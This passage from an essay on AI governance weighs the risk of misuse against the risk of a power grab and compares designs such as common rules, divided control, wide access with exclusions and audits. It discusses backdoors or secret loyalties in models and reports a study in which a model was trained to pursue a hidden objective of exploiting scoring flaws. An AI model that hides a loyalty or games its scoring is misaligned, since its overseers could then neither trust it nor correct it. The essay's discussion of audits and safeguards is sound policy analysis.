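Even well-meant monitoring of AI use would expose many innocent people's conversations. Suppose a billion people use AI models and 1,000 of them want help with a mass attack. A monitoring program that catches all 1,000 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would send conversations from about a million innocent people to human reviewers. An official who could search those conversations would learn a lot about journalists and political opponents.

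Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" as a partial answer. Several independent parties would have to consent before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. A program inside an AI company, for example, could check messages for a short list of dangers, such as designing a pathogen, and keep no record of anything else. Reviewers would see flagged messages without names and would need a court's approval to learn a name. This would make abuse harder, but a government that controlled the courts could still get the names.

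The same calculation applies in reverse to open release. If open release lowered the risk of a power grab from 3% to 2%, it would reduce total risk only while the risk of misuse stayed below about 4%. Even that reduction might not happen, because equal access to weights doesn't give people equal power. A dissident with eight chips and a government with a million can run the same model, but the government can run far more copies. People who inspect an openly released model also learn little about secret loyalties in newer models that the developer keeps private.

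Whether publishing a model does more good than harm therefore depends on what the model can do. Publishing a model that can translate, write programs and summarise laws helps journalists and small businesses, and adds little to a terrorist's abilities. But if a model can guide a novice through making a virus, publishing it helps a murderer much more than it limits a government's power.

### Designs that could reduce both risks

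Several designs fall between one unchecked project and unrestricted competition.

| Design | Effect on misuse | Effect on power grabs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several projects under common rules | Lower, if every project follows them | Lower, if rivals can expose abuses | The regulator may favour one company |
| One project with divided control | Lower | Probably higher than with several projects | The project may ignore its limits |
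| Wide access with narrow exclusions | Lower than with open release | Lower than with exclusive access | The list of exclusions may grow |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Little change | Lower | Auditors may miss a well-hidden loyalty |

**Several projects under common rules.** Companies would keep competing, but each would need approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. All would meet the same security and testing requirements, so no company would lose customers by being careful. Government departments could buy critical systems from several suppliers, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. If an army bought equally from four suppliers, a secret loyalty built in by one would affect only a quarter of its systems. The approving body would be powerful, so it should publish its standards, and companies should be able to appeal its decisions in court.

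Forethought describes a centralized project with divided control. The project would be limited to doing the initial, most expensive stage of training and testing the results for safety, and it could not lobby politicians or invest in media companies. Private companies would adapt its models and compete to sell them. This could give the public wide access without a race to train larger models. But a backdoor in the original model could survive in every company's version, so an army that bought from four of these companies would be much less protected than one that bought from four independent developers. Hadshar and Davidson also ask what would stop a project from ignoring its limits once it was powerful enough.

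Dividing control among countries might make a power grab less likely. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours an international project and includes a draft treaty. In a podcast about related work, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar discusses Intelsat, which countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, as a model for treating AGI as commercial infrastructure. Intelsat gave members votes according to their investment, but its permanent agreement capped any one member's share of the vote at 40%. A similar cap could keep the United States from controlling an AGI project alone, but the cap would do little if American officials physically controlled all the data centres.

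The public could use most capabilities, while only vetted users could get help with the most dangerous tasks, such as designing pathogens. Several institutions should decide who qualifies, and the opposition, courts and independent researchers should have access to models about as capable as the government's. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a leading project could also be required to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, those developers would be about a year behind the leader. They would need strong security, since each additional copy of the weights could be stolen.

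**Audits for secret loyalties** are useful under every other design. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which had only an ordinary user's access, did not. This suggests that auditors need more than an ordinary user's access. It doesn't show that they could find a loyalty that a company's leaders had tried to hide, because the objective in the test was to exploit flaws in how the researchers scored the model. Auditors should also examine who can change the training data, and repeat the audit after every later round of training.

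The most promising combination is several projects under common rules, wide access with narrow exclusions, and audits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it cuts the risk of misuse by only a quarter, to 2.25%, and lowers the risk of a power grab to 2.5%. Total risk falls from 12.4% to 11.2%. A merger that halves the risk of misuse but raises the risk of a power grab to 4% lowers total risk only to 11.9%. A weaker measure against misuse can therefore be the safer choice if it doesn't make a power grab more likely.

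A merger might still be necessary if competing companies refused to follow common rules or couldn't protect their models. Legislators should therefore decide in advance who would audit the merged project, who else would have access to its models and which people its director couldn't dismiss. They will have much less influence over these decisions once the project has AI systems that nobody else can match.
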